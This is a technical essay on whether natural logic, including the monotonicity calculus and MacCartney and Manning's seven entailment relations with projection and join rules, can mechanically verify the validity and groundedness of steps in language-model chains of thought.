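# Can natural logic make the reasoning steps of language models mechanically checkable?

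## What it means to check a reasoning step mechanically

Natural logic is a family of formal systems whose rules apply to ordinary sentences, or to structures close to them. Most formal logic works on symbols, so someone has to translate a sentence into symbols before applying a rule. Natural logic avoids most of that translation. For example, we can infer "every poodle barked" from "every dog barked" by replacing "dog" with a narrower term. Logicians and linguists developed these systems to describe how people reason in their own language. The question of whether they could also check reasoning written by a machine is newer.

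Large language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on a great deal of it. When a user asks such a model a hard question, it usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before its answer. A chain of thought consists of steps, each with one or more premises and a single conclusion. For example, "Every dog in the yard barked; Rex is a dog in the yard; so Rex barked" is a step with two premises.

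A premise entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premise is true. Computational linguists study this relation through natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle", contradicts "Stimpy is a poodle", and leaves "Stimpy is asleep" open. The standard in NLI is a little looser than a logician's. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, describe the task as determining whether a hypothesis can "reasonably be inferred", and a reasonable inference may rely on common knowledge.

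### Valid steps and grounded steps

A step can go wrong in two ways, which Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, define separately. Take a step with premises p₁ to pₙ and conclusion c. The step is valid if

p₁, …, pₙ ⊢ c

where the sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. The step is grounded if each of its premises comes either from the text that the model had to work from or from the conclusion of an earlier step. A step can have either property without the other.

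Their example concerns a video game. The text contains the rule that if a game is in the Top List, then either the critics acclaimed it or it sold a million copies. It also states that "Legend of Zelda" is in the list and that the critics did not acclaim it, so it follows in one valid step that the game sold a million copies. The chain of thought in the example reaches this correct answer through two faulty steps. The first step uses the rule and the game's place in the list to conclude that the critics acclaimed it. This step is grounded, since both premises are in the text, but it is invalid because the rule leaves two options open. The second step adds the rule that any game the critics acclaim sells a million copies. The conclusion that the game sold a million copies then follows validly, but the added rule is not in the text.

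If every step in a chain is valid and grounded, the final answer follows from the text, because the text supports each conclusion used in a later step. A single invalid or ungrounded step removes this guarantee for every conclusion that depends on it. In the Zelda chain, the false claim about the critics counts as a grounded premise of the second step because it was the conclusion of the first.

Groundedness is also stricter here than in ordinary usage, because a step can fail even when its premises are true. Suppose a problem asks how many apples someone eats in November at four a day. A step that uses the fact that November has 30 days fails a strict test, because the problem does not state it. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) allows such common knowledge. This is more convenient, but a person or a program then has to decide what counts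 as common knowledge.

Real models can also reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Ling and colleagues print GPT-3.5's solution to a school problem, which is to find how much more likely a die is to land on a number above three than to land on even numbers twice in a row. The correct working is 1/2 − 1/4, or 25%. The model miscounted both cases and wrote 1/3 − 1/12, which also equals 25%.

Recent models also reach some right answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained an error in the reasoning. Most of the errors were harmless because the model repaired them, they concerned a side remark, or the answer came out the same despite a slip in the calculation.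 Only two solutions had an error in the argument that supported the answer. One question asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026) found a much higher figure in *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning over a given text. Of the chains with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. But Pham and colleagues built the test set from chains on which their automatic judges disagreed, so the figure describes difficult cases, not ordinary use. It is also a share of flawed chains, whereas the two physics solutions are a share of all 154 right answers.

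So a step checker is probably more useful for questions whose answers nobody knows yet than for catching correct answers reached through faulty steps. Without an answer key to compare the final line with, a reader has to judge the answer mostly by its steps.

### What makes a check mechanical

One way to check a chain of thought is to have a second language model read it. Sadeddine and Suchanek found that language models do this fairly well, but objected that using one black box to check another adds little trust. Yeadon and colleagues give a more specific reason for caution. They showed seven models the same flawed physics solutions twice, changing only the answer labelled correct in the prompt. The models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often when that answer matched the solution's own wrong conclusion than when it was the true answer.

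A mechanical check is meant to exclude influences of this kind. A fixed program compares each line of a proof with a short list of rules and accepts the proof only if every line obeys one of them. For example, one rule might allow the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The program can apply this rule without any information about what A and B mean. Given the Zelda text, the rule yields "the critics acclaimed it or it sold a million", and no rule in a reasonable list leads from that statement to "the critics acclaimed it". The program therefore rejects the first step of the example. It accepts the second step, whose invented premise has to be caught by a separate test of groundedness.

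*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes a standard for such programs from computer-checked mathematics. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the system stores the complete low-level proof so that an independent program can check it later. The proof may take up several megabytes, but the checker is small, and anyone who doubts the result can run their own. The proof can come from any source, including a language model, because the checker will catch any line that breaks a rule.

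*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates two questions about a checked proof: whether it is a derivation in the formal system, and whether it proves the theorem it is claimed to prove. Independent checking settles only the first, so the program cannot catch a valid proof of the wrong thing. The second question is harder for an English sentence than for most theorems, because several things have to be done before the rules can be applied.

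One input is the parse, the analysis of how the words of a sentence group together. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, gives the example "Johan harmed no men and ladies". The sentence means that Johan harmed no ladies if "no" covers both nouns, but that he did harm ladies if it covers only "men". A program with the wrong parse will prove the wrong conclusion without breaking a rule. Another input is the translation, for systems that use one. Sánchez Valencia (1991), in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*, observes that some English speakers take "All men are not perceptive" to mean that not all men are perceptive, and "Every man is not perceptive" to mean that no man is, although "all" and "every" are normally translated by the same symbol.

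A mechanical check also depends on the meanings of words and phrases. Sadeddine and Suchanek built a checker called VANESSA, which splits sentences at words like "and" and "if", uses an NLI model to decide which of the simple pieces entail one another, and applies logical rules to the result. It accepted this step: all professional tennis players are athletes, Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The NLI model had wrongly labelled "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", and the rules validly derived the conclusion from that error. Sadeddine and Suchanek suspect that the NLI model used background knowledge about Djokovic.

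### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a reasoning step. Its precision is the share of accepted steps that are valid, and its recall is the share of valid steps that it accepts. If 60 of a model's 100 steps are valid and a cautious checker accepts 20 steps, 19 of them valid, its precision is 95% and its recall is about 32%. A checker that accepts every step has a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%, which is simply the share of the model's steps that are valid. If the model had written 95 valid steps, accepting everything would also have given a precision of 95%. A checker's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the steps were valid.

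Accepting a bad step usually costs more than rejecting a good one. After a wrong rejection, somebody has to read the step, which they would have had to do anyway without a checker. After a wrong acceptance, nobody looks, and later steps may build on the result. For this reason Sadeddine and Suchanek, in their annotated benchmark of reasoning steps, report a score that favours precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

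The cautious checker in the example gets 0.68 on this score, and the useless one gets 0.65. The more familiar F₁ score, which weights precision and recall equally, ranks the useless checker higher, at 0.75 against 0.475.

A checker's low recall can matter more when its verdicts are used to train a model. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes a training method that adds a conclusion to the proof only after it passes a formal check. If the checker used for this had low recall, the model could learn to avoid valid reasoning that the checker can't verify.

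### Where natural logic comes from

Natural logic is meant to avoid the need to translate sentences fully into formal logic. MacCartney and Manning ask how to show that "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected, even after adjusting for inflation" supports "Every big company in the poll reported cost increases". The textbook method translates both sentences into first-order logic, the standard symbolic language of "all", "some", "and" and "not", then runs a theorem prover. They point out that the first sentence is hard to translate fully and accurately, and they cite a 2005 system that found proofs for less than 4% of the problems in an NLI competition. Yet most of the difficult material does not matter to the inference. One can drop the clause about inflation, and narrow "firm" to "big company" after "every", without knowing how to put either sentence into symbols. The 4% figure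 is out of date now that language models do the translating, as in *LogicTrack* (2026), which turns each step into a formula for a solver to test. But that approach still requires someone to trust the translation, which natural logic does not need.

The idea is much older than computers. Aristotle's syllogisms already worked on sentences such as "Every S is a P", and medieval logicians, and later Leibniz, looked for rules that would cover more of the language. Van Benthem rejects as "historically quite false" the common claim in modern textbooks that this tradition failed on De Morgan's nineteenth-century example, "All horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails". The linguist George Lakoff used the name "natural logic" in 1970 for a logic of this kind. In the 1980s van Benthem proposed a set of simple reasoning modules to operate directly on the surface of sentences, and Sánchez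 Valencia, whose dissertation he supervised, developed this into "a proof system tailored directly for natural language". Its rules apply to a sentence's grammatical analysis. Van Benthem later admitted that he was not entirely happy with the outcome, because a system that needs a full parse is some way from reasoning on the surface.

### The argument in four premises

The hope that natural logic could check chains of thought, and that the check would reveal something about the model, depends on four claims:

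1. The step has a proof in the calculus.
2. The rules of the calculus are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.
3. The inputs to the proof, chiefly the parse and the word meanings, are right.
4. The written step bears on how the model reached its answer.

The claims can fail independently. If a valid step has no proof in the calculus, the checker rejects it, which lowers recall. Unsound rules and wrong inputs both lead the checker to accept invalid steps, which lowers precision, but people have to look for the two faults in different places. Soundness is a mathematical property that logicians can prove once and for all. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) discusses such a result for one central calculus, along with a proof that the calculus is complete, meaning that it can derive everything that follows within its own language.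 No such proof covers the inputs, and VANESSA accepted the step about Djokovic even though its rules are sound.

The fourth claim differs from the first three because no improvement to the checker could make it true. Pham and colleagues distinguish a step that the source text supports from a step that reflects the model's own process, and note that a step can be either without being the other. A model might reach an answer in a way it never writes down, then produce a flawless derivation of it. The first three claims would still be useful, because if they hold for every step and every step is grounded, the answer follows from the text. A reader can then accept it based on the written argument, however the model produced that argument. The fourth is necessary only for someone who wants to use the check to learn about the model, for instance to predict how it will reason about the next question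 when no checker is running.

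## Monotonicity: when a word may be replaced by a broader or narrower one

If "every dog barked" is true, it stays true when "dog" is replaced by a narrower term such as "poodle". The same replacement can make "some dog barked" false, so the difference must come from "every" and "some". Van Benthem and Sánchez Valencia's monotonicity calculus turns this observation into rules that determine, for each position in a sentence, whether a broader term, a narrower term or neither can go there without making a true sentence false.

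### Upward, downward and neither

Monotonicity comes from mathematics, where a function is increasing if larger inputs give larger outputs. To apply it to language, we need an order on expressions. We write x ≤ y when x is at least as narrow as y, so poodle ≤ dog. For sentences, x ≤ y means that x entails y. Every expression satisfies x ≤ x, and if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. Such an order is a preorder. It need not rank every pair. For example, neither "cat" nor "dog" is narrower than the other.

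A word like "without" then acts as a function, which takes a phrase and gives back a larger phrase. A function f is

- upward monotone if x ≤ y always implies f(x) ≤ f(y);
- downward monotone if x ≤ y always implies f(y) ≤ f(x);
- non-monotone if neither of these holds.

"Without" is downward, since "without a doubt" entails "without a reasonable doubt". The order can also apply to things other than categories. Icard and Moss point out that "lives in" is upward for places, because whoever lives in Paris lives in France, and "lasts more than" is downward for lengths of time.

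Determiners such as "every" take two arguments, a noun and a predicate, and can treat them differently:

| Determiner | First argument (noun) | Second argument (predicate) |
|---|---|---|
| some | Upward: "Some poodle barked" entails "Some dog barked" | Upward: "Some dog barked loudly" entails "Some dog barked" |
| no | Downward: "No dog barked" entails "No poodle barked" | Downward: "No dog barked" entails "No dog barked loudly" |
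| every | Downward: "Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked" | Upward: "Every dog barked loudly" entails "Every dog barked" |
| not every | Upward: "Not every poodle barked" entails "Not every dog barked" | Downward: "Not every dog barked" entails "Not every dog barked loudly" |
| most | Non-monotone: "Most dogs barked" and "Most poodles barked" do not entail each other | Upward: "Most dogs barked loudly" entails "Most dogs barked" |

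The row for "not every" is the row for "every" with both directions reversed, because negation is downward. The word "if" follows the same pattern as "every", downward in the condition and upward in the consequence.

### Finding the polarity of a word

Monotonicity is a property of functions, and a word often sits inside several functions at once. Moss (2017), in the lecture slides *Monotonicity Calculus*, uses arithmetic to explain how their effects on order combine. The example compares (7 + 1/4)⁻³ with (7 + 1/π²)⁻³ without a calculator, starting from 2 ≤ π. Taking reciprocals reverses the order, so 1/π ≤ 1/2. Squaring positive numbers preserves it, so 1/π² ≤ 1/4, and adding 7 preserves it too. Raising to the power −3 reverses the order again, which cancels the first reversal and gives (7 + 1/4)⁻³ ≤ (7 + 1/π²)⁻³.

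Van Benthem proposed the corresponding procedure for sentences in 1986. It gives each position a polarity, the mark that says which replacements are safe there:

1. Parse the sentence into a tree in which each phrase consists of a function and its argument.
2. Mark each function + if it is upward in that argument, − if it is downward, and · if it is neither.
3. Label the whole sentence +.
4. Work from the whole sentence towards the individual words. At each phrase, the function takes over the phrase's label, and the argument gets that label multiplied by the function's mark.

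The labels multiply like positive and negative numbers, so + times − is − and − times − is +. Anything multiplied by · is ·. A word whose final label is + can be replaced by a broader term, and one labelled − by a narrower term. A word labelled · cannot be replaced by either. Van Eijck's *Natural Logic for Natural Language* gives a variant of the procedure that starts at one word and works outwards to the sentence.

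Take "Nobody can enter without pants". MacCartney and Manning (2008), in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, analyse the same sentence with "a shirt" in place of "pants". Following their analysis, the tree is

nobody (can ((without pants) enter))

The labels come out as follows:

- The whole sentence has the label +.
- "Nobody" is downward, so its argument, "can enter without pants", gets + times −, which is −.
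- "Can" is upward, so "enter without pants" gets − times +, which is −.
- Within that phrase, "without pants" is a function that applies to "enter", so it takes over the label −.
- "Without" is downward, so "pants" gets − times −, which is +.

A broader term may therefore replace "pants", so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". The entailment holds because anyone with no clothes on also has no pants on, so a rule that keeps out everyone without pants keeps them out too.

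A checker that ignored polarity and always allowed a broader term would accept this step, but only by luck. It would also accept "Jack entered without pants, so Jack entered without clothes", although Jack may have been wearing a kilt. A checker that treated every sentence with a negative word as downward would reject the valid step and accept its converse, from "Nobody can enter without clothes" to "Nobody can enter without pants", which fails if kilts are allowed.

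Some reversals involve no negative word. Icard and Moss give the example "Everything which sees every cat runs", which entails "Everything which sees every animal runs". "Cat" can be replaced by a broader term because it falls under two uses of "every". In *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, MacCartney and Manning (2007) found that most systems of the time were "easily confounded" by such inferences. Many of these systems relied on word overlap between two sentences, and a simple count of shared words is the same whichever sentence comes first.

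### The rules of the calculus

Once every function has a mark, a few rules are enough to write proofs. Icard, Moss and Tune (2017) state these rules in *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness* using types, which specify a function's input and output. Let p be the type of predicates such as "dog" and "barked", and t the type of sentences. Upward functions from σ to τ have type σ →⁺ τ, downward ones have type σ →⁻ τ, and those with no known direction have type σ →· τ. "Every" then has the type p →⁻ (p →⁺ t), because it takes a noun, in which it is downward, and then a predicate, in which it is upward, to form a sentence. Types also rule out senseless comparisons, such as whether every ≤ cat, while allowing meaningful ones, such as whether every ≤ most.

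| Rule | Given | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | nothing | M ≤ M |
| Transitivity | M ≤ N and N ≤ O | M ≤ O |
| Monotone replacement | N ≤ O, and M has type σ →⁺ τ | M(N) ≤ M(O) |
| Antitone replacement | N ≤ O, and M has type σ →⁻ τ | M(O) ≤ M(N) |
| Pointwise rule | M ≤ N, where M and N are functions | M(O) ≤ N(O) |

("Antitone" is the mathematical term for downward monotone.) The table has no replacement rule for a function marked ·, so nothing inside such a function can be replaced. The 2017 system has three more rules, which deal with variables and with moving from a specific type to a more general one.

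The proof about pants now takes five lines:

1. pants ≤ clothes (assumption)
2. without clothes ≤ without pants (antitone replacement)
3. enter without clothes ≤ enter without pants (pointwise rule)
4. can enter without clothes ≤ can enter without pants (monotone replacement)
5. nobody can enter without pants ≤ nobody can enter without clothes (antitone replacement)

A program can check each line by looking at the types and the line before.

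The assumptions can be more elaborate than pairs of words. Icard and colleagues derive "Few marsupials deftly soar" from "All mammals run". They assume that marsupials are mammals, that soaring is flying, and that doing something deftly is doing it. They also assume that, for any group of animals, if all of them run then few of them fly. The proof goes from "All mammals run" to "All marsupials run", then to "Few marsupials fly", "Few marsupials soar" and finally "Few marsupials deftly soar". Each step obeys the rules, but a reader who knows that ducks both run and fly will still reject the conclusion, because the assumption about running and flying is false.

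### What soundness guarantees

*A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions* (Icard and Moss, 2013) states what follows from the polarity labels. Let S be a sentence that contains the phrase u, let u ≤ v, and let S′ be S with v in place of u. If the procedure labels u with +, then S ≤ S′. If it labels u with −, then S′ ≤ S. This holds under every interpretation of the words in which each function has the property its mark indicates.

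So if the tree, the marks and the assumed order among words are all correct, a proof in the calculus never leads from a true sentence to a false one. Because entailment is transitive, this holds for any number of replacements in a row.

The guarantee holds even when other parts of the sentence's meaning are unsettled. Icard and Moss discuss "Most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home". Speakers may be unable to say whether this requires most of these people to speak all the foreign languages they know at home or just one, but on either reading the sentence entails that most of them speak it at home or at work. Translating the sentence into first-order logic would require choosing a reading first.

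Even the order of "every" and "some" depends on an assumption. MacCartney and Manning accept every ≤ some, which means that "Every solution is positive" entails "Some solution is positive". In modern logic, if an equation has no solutions, the first sentence is true and the second is false. They therefore assume that the noun applies to at least one thing. This is reasonable for news articles but less safe for checking a mathematical argument.

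A person or a program can supply the marks. Words like "any" and "yet" occur mostly in downward positions. For example, "No one found any evidence" is grammatical, but "Everyone found any evidence" is not. Icard and Moss describe a 2009 method by Danescu and colleagues that looks for expressions that appear unusually often with such words. It found many downward expressions missing from earlier lists, with a precision of 80%. That would be a good start for a linguist compiling a list by hand, but a checker that used the output without review would have the wrong mark for one in five of the expressions.

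### What the completeness theorems prove

The calculus is complete if its rules can derive every conclusion that holds in all structures where the assumptions hold. A structure interprets the language by assigning an ordered set to each basic type, a collection of functions to each function type, and a meaning to each word.

The meaning of a completeness theorem depends on which structures it covers. In a full structure, a type such as σ →⁺ τ contains all the upward functions from σ to τ. General structures, also called Henkin structures, may leave some functions out, as long as enough remain to interpret every expression. Completeness is easier to prove for general structures because they include more possible counterexamples. Fewer conclusions hold in all of them, so the rules have less to derive.

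Icard and colleagues proved completeness for general structures, in a language with variables, but left completeness for full structures open. They also proved that, in a fully simplified expression, all occurrences of a variable have the label + exactly when the expression is upward in that variable in every structure. The labelling therefore finds every upward position that the marks alone can establish.

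Moss and Icard (2022), in *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, proved the first theorem for full structures, with three restrictions. The language has no variables. Any two elements of a basic type must have some element above both and some element below both. And the calculus needs extra rules, one of which works as follows. Suppose f is upward, g is downward and f ≤ g. For any a and b, the structure has some c above both, so

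f(a) ≤ f(c) ≤ g(c) ≤ g(b)

and the extra rule allows f(a) ≤ g(b) without naming c. The condition is harmless for predicates, since "dog or cat" lies above both "dog" and "cat". It fails for individuals in the usual treatment, where nothing lies above both Rex and Fido. Moss and Icard believe that the basic five rules are complete for full structures without the extra condition, but they did not find a proof.

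Moss and Icard proved that the restriction on variables is unavoidable. Their counterexample has three assumptions with variables, which a full structure can satisfy only if all elements of the basic type are equivalent, so c ≤ d must hold for any two constants c and d of that type. The rules cannot derive this, because from these assumptions they produce only inequalities with the same basic constants on both sides. Moss and Icard also mention an error that has yet to be corrected in one of three earlier works on richer systems, so the 2017 theorem is perhaps best treated as provisional.

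These gaps probably matter less for a checker than a limit common to all the theorems, which is that the calculus uses only a word's type, its marks and its place in the order. "No dog is a cat" entails "No cat is a dog", but the rules cannot derive this, because swapping the arguments is not valid for other functions with the same two minus signs. The rules also cannot express that two terms, such as "cat" and "dog", exclude each other. A complete calculus can therefore still have low recall on ordinary English.

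### Hard cases

"Exactly five" is non-monotone in both arguments. If exactly five dogs barked, a parrot may have barked as well, so "Exactly five animals barked" does not follow. Neither does "Exactly five poodles barked". Given the assumption exactly five ≤ at least five, the calculus can still derive "At least five animals barked" from "Exactly five dogs barked", because "at least five" is upward in both arguments. Moss also treats the number as an argument. "At least" is downward in its number, so "At least two people walk" can be proved from "More than three people walk".

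The noun after "most" cannot safely be replaced by a narrower or broader one. Suppose there are ten dogs, four of them poodles. If only the other six bark, most dogs barked but no poodle did. If only the poodles bark, most poodles barked but most dogs did not. The mark · also applies to everything inside the noun phrase: in "Most dogs without collars barked", no replacement for "collars" is safe, although "without" on its own would allow a narrower word. "Most" can still appear in a conclusion. Given every ≤ most, "Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked", which entails "Most poodles barked".

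In "Only John ate vegetables", replacing "vegetables" with the narrower "kale" requires an extra premise. The sentence entails that nobody else ate kale, but not that John did, since he may have eaten only spinach. Adding that somebody ate kale makes the inference valid, because that person must have been John. Superlatives behave similarly. "Rex is the tallest dog" entails "Rex is the tallest poodle" only if we add that Rex is a poodle, since he may be a greyhound. In both cases a cautious checker should mark the position · unless the chain of thought supplies the missing premise.

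Whether one may delete an adjective is a separate question from whether one may replace the noun after it. A large mouse is a mouse, so deleting "large" is safe, but a large mouse is not a large animal, so replacing "mouse" with "animal" is not. Icard and colleagues treat the adverb "deftly" the same way. They assume that deftly soaring is soaring, but they give "deftly" a type with the mark ·, which rules out replacing what it modifies with a broader or narrower term.

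"Former" fails both tests. A former senator is normally not a senator, and may not be a former politician either, since he or she may have become a governor. "Alleged" fails only the first. An alleged murderer may be innocent, but is presumably also an alleged criminal. MacCartney and Manning treat most deletions as a move to a broader term, as from "red socks" to "socks", and make exceptions for words such as "not". A checker built on that default needs further exceptions for "former" and "alleged", or it would accept inferences such as "Ann is an alleged thief, so Ann is a thief".

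## Seven relations between expressions and the rules for combining them

The monotonicity calculus cannot derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat" because it cannot express that two terms exclude each other. MacCartney (2009) illustrates this in *Natural Language Inference* with a chain of four sentences: Garfield is a cat; Garfield is a mammal; Garfield is not a fish; Garfield is not a carp. The calculus can move from "cat" to the broader "mammal" and from "not a fish" to "not a carp", but not from "mammal" to "not a fish".

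MacCartney and Manning closed this gap by adding relations of exclusion, along with rules for how they behave inside a sentence and how they combine.

### The seven relations

To list every relation two terms can have, MacCartney and Manning compare the sets of things the terms apply to. Two sets x and y divide the universe into four regions: things in both sets, things only in x, things only in y, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns. In nine of these, x or y contains either nothing or everything, as with "round square cupola" or "exists". MacCartney and Manning set those nine aside because such terms are rare in everyday speech. Seven relations remain:

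| Relation | Symbol | Example (x, y) | Condition on the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | ≡ | couch, sofa | x and y are the same set |
| Forward entailment | ⊏ | crow, bird | x lies inside y, and y is larger |
| Reverse entailment | ⊐ | European, French | y lies inside x, and x is larger |
| Negation | ^ | human, nonhuman | no overlap, and everything is in x or y |
| Alternation | ∣ | cat, dog | no overlap, but some things are in neither |
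| Cover | ⌣ | animal, nonhuman | some overlap, and everything is in x or y |
| Independence | # | hungry, hippo | all other cases |

Exactly one of these seven relations holds between any two terms of the same type, once we exclude terms that apply to nothing or everything. The list includes cover because negating two terms that exclude each other produces it. Cover looks odd because people seldom need to say that everything is an animal or a nonhuman.

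The same relations apply to sentences if we treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is a dog" are related by alternation, because they cannot both be true but can both be false. The relation between a premise and a hypothesis determines which of the three NLI verdicts applies. The premise entails the hypothesis if the relation is equivalence or forward entailment, contradicts it if the relation is negation or alternation, and does neither if the relation is reverse entailment, cover or independence.

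Most opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", are related by alternation rather than negation, since soup can be lukewarm. A checker that recorded them as negations would wrongly accept "The soup is not hot, so the soup is cold".

### How a sentence changes the relation between two words

"Cat" and "dog" exclude each other, but "eats cats" and "eats dogs" do not, because an animal can eat both. MacCartney and Manning therefore give each function a projectivity signature, a table showing how it changes each relation between the phrases put inside it. The signature extends the upward and downward marks of the monotonicity calculus to the relations of exclusion. Several determiners turn out to share one:

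| Expression, and the argument that changes | ⊏ | ⊐ | ^ | ∣ | ⌣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | ⊐ | ⊏ | ^ | ⌣ | ∣ |
| some (noun or predicate); not every (noun) | ⊏ | ⊐ | ⌣ | # | ⌣ |
| no (noun or predicate); every (noun) | ⊐ | ⊏ | ∣ | # | ∣ |
| every (predicate); most (predicate) | ⊏ | ⊐ | ∣ | ∣ | # |
| not every (predicate) | ⊐ | ⊏ | ⌣ | ⌣ | # |
| most (noun) | # | # | # | # | # |

All of these expressions leave equivalence and independence unchanged. In the row for "not", alternation becomes cover. Since nothing is both a cat and a dog, everything falls under at least one of "not a cat" and "not a dog", and a parrot falls under both.

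"Every" preserves alternation in its predicate, so "Everyone was early" excludes "Everyone was late". "Some" does not preserve it, because one person can be early and another late. Several entries also assume that the determiner's other argument is neither empty nor universal, much as every ≤ some assumes that the noun applies to at least one thing.

Verbs are harder to classify. Most behave like "eats", but "is married to a German" excludes "is married to an Italian" if a person has only one spouse. MacCartney says that clean examples of such verbs are hard to find, since even marriage can involve several spouses. A checker would need data on whether each verb allows more than one object at a time.

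### "Refuse to", "manage to" and similar verbs

Some verbs carry information about whether the action after them took place. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen had classified these verbs in 2006 by what they imply in positive and in negative sentences. "He managed to escape" implies that he escaped, and "He didn't manage to escape" implies that he didn't. "He refused to dance" implies that he didn't dance, while "He didn't refuse to dance" leaves the matter open. MacCartney and Manning turn this classification into relations by asking what happens when an edit deletes the verb:

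| Deleted verb | Relation | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| manage to | ≡ | He managed to escape / He escaped |
| be forced to | ⊏ | He was forced to sell / He sold |
| be permitted to | ⊐ | He was permitted to live / He lived |
| fail to | ^ | He failed to pay / He paid |
| refuse to | ∣ | He refused to fight / He fought |
| hesitate to | ⌣ | He hesitated to ask / He asked |

"Refused to fight" and "fought" stand in alternation instead of negation because a man whom nobody asked to fight may have done neither.

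These verbs also affect what comes after them. "He refused to dance" entails "He refused to tango", so "refuse to" is downward. In MacCartney's fuller tables it has the same signature as "no", and "fail to" has the same signature as "not".

The treatment fails for verbs like "admit". "He admitted that he knew" entails "He knew", so deleting "admitted that" should give forward entailment. Under "not" this becomes reverse entailment, so "He didn't know" would entail "He didn't admit that he knew", and both sentences could be true together. But someone who says "He didn't admit that he knew" normally takes for granted that he did know. Linguists call this a presupposition, and negation does not reverse it. MacCartney left presuppositions out of the theory. The program built on the theory still uses the faulty entry because it gives the right answer more often than not.

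### The method, step by step

To find the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, MacCartney and Manning proceed as follows:

1. Find a sequence of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word or phrase.
2. Give each edit a lexical relation, based only on the words involved. A replacement gets the relation between the old phrase and the new one. A deletion normally gets ⊏ and an insertion ⊐. Inserting or deleting "not" gets ^.
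3. Project the lexical relation outwards through the sentence, changing it according to the signature of each function around the edited phrase. The result is the relation between the sentence before the edit and the sentence after it.
4. Join these sentence relations in order.

The result is a natural-logic proof: a sequence of edits, each labelled with a relation, from which a program can compute the verdict. The join in the last step combines a relation R between x and y with a relation S between y and z:

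R ⋈ S = {⟨x, z⟩ : for some y, x R y and y S z}

For example, "fish" and "human" are related by alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" by negation. No fish is human, so every fish is nonhuman, but some nonhuman things are not fish. Joining alternation with negation therefore gives forward entailment.

That join is what the Stimpy inference needs. MacCartney and Manning's proof has three edits:

| Edit | New sentence | Lexical relation | After projection | Joined so far |
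|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "cat" with "dog" | Stimpy is a dog | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Insert "not" | Stimpy is not a dog | negation | negation | forward entailment |
| Replace "dog" with "poodle" | Stimpy is not a poodle | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

Replacing "dog" with the narrower "poodle" gives reverse entailment, which "not" turns into forward entailment. Joining two forward entailments gives another, so the premise entails the hypothesis. The intermediate sentence "Stimpy is a dog" is false, but the proof is still valid because it never asserts that sentence and only records how each sentence relates to the one before.

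We can also insert "not" first:

| Edit | New sentence | Lexical relation | After projection | Joined so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | Stimpy is not a cat | negation | negation | negation |
| Replace "cat" with "dog" | Stimpy is not a dog | alternation | cover | forward entailment |
| Replace "dog" with "poodle" | Stimpy is not a poodle | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

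This time the edit from "cat" to "dog" happens inside "not", so alternation becomes cover, which means that at least one of "Stimpy is not a cat" and "Stimpy is not a dog" must be true. If Stimpy is a cat, the first is false, so the second is true. The result is again forward entailment.

The same rules reject a similar but invalid inference, "Stimpy is not a cat, so Stimpy is a poodle". Deleting "not" gives negation, replacing "cat" with "poodle" gives alternation, and joining the two gives reverse entailment, which means that the conclusion entails the premise but does not follow from it.

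### What joining loses

MacCartney computed the joins by extending the set diagram to three sets, which divide the universe into eight regions and so allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns of empty and non-empty regions. For each pair of relations, a short program finds the patterns that fit and reads off the possible relations between x and z. In the table below, the row gives the earlier relation and the column the later one, and a question mark means that several results are possible:

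| | ⊏ | ⊐ | ^ | ∣ | ⌣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊏ | ⊏ | ? | ∣ | ∣ | ? |
| ⊐ | ? | ⊐ | ⌣ | ? | ⌣ |
| ^ | ⌣ | ∣ | ≡ | ⊐ | ⊏ |
| ∣ | ? | ∣ | ⊏ | ? | ⊏ |
| ⌣ | ⌣ | ? | ⊐ | ⊐ | ? |

Joining any relation with equivalence leaves that relation unchanged. With independence included, 17 of the 49 possible joins are indeterminate. Joining two alternations is indeterminate, for example, because the result depends on the terms. "Gasoline" excludes "water" and "water" excludes "petrol", but gasoline is petrol. "Rose" excludes "orchid" and "orchid" excludes "daisy", and a rose is not a daisy. From the two exclusions alone, we can conclude only that the outer terms together do not cover everything.

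The possible results of an indeterminate join always include independence, and joining independence with any relation may give independence again. So once a proof contains an indeterminate join, no later edit can restore a definite verdict. MacCartney's program therefore loses nothing by recording all such results as independence.

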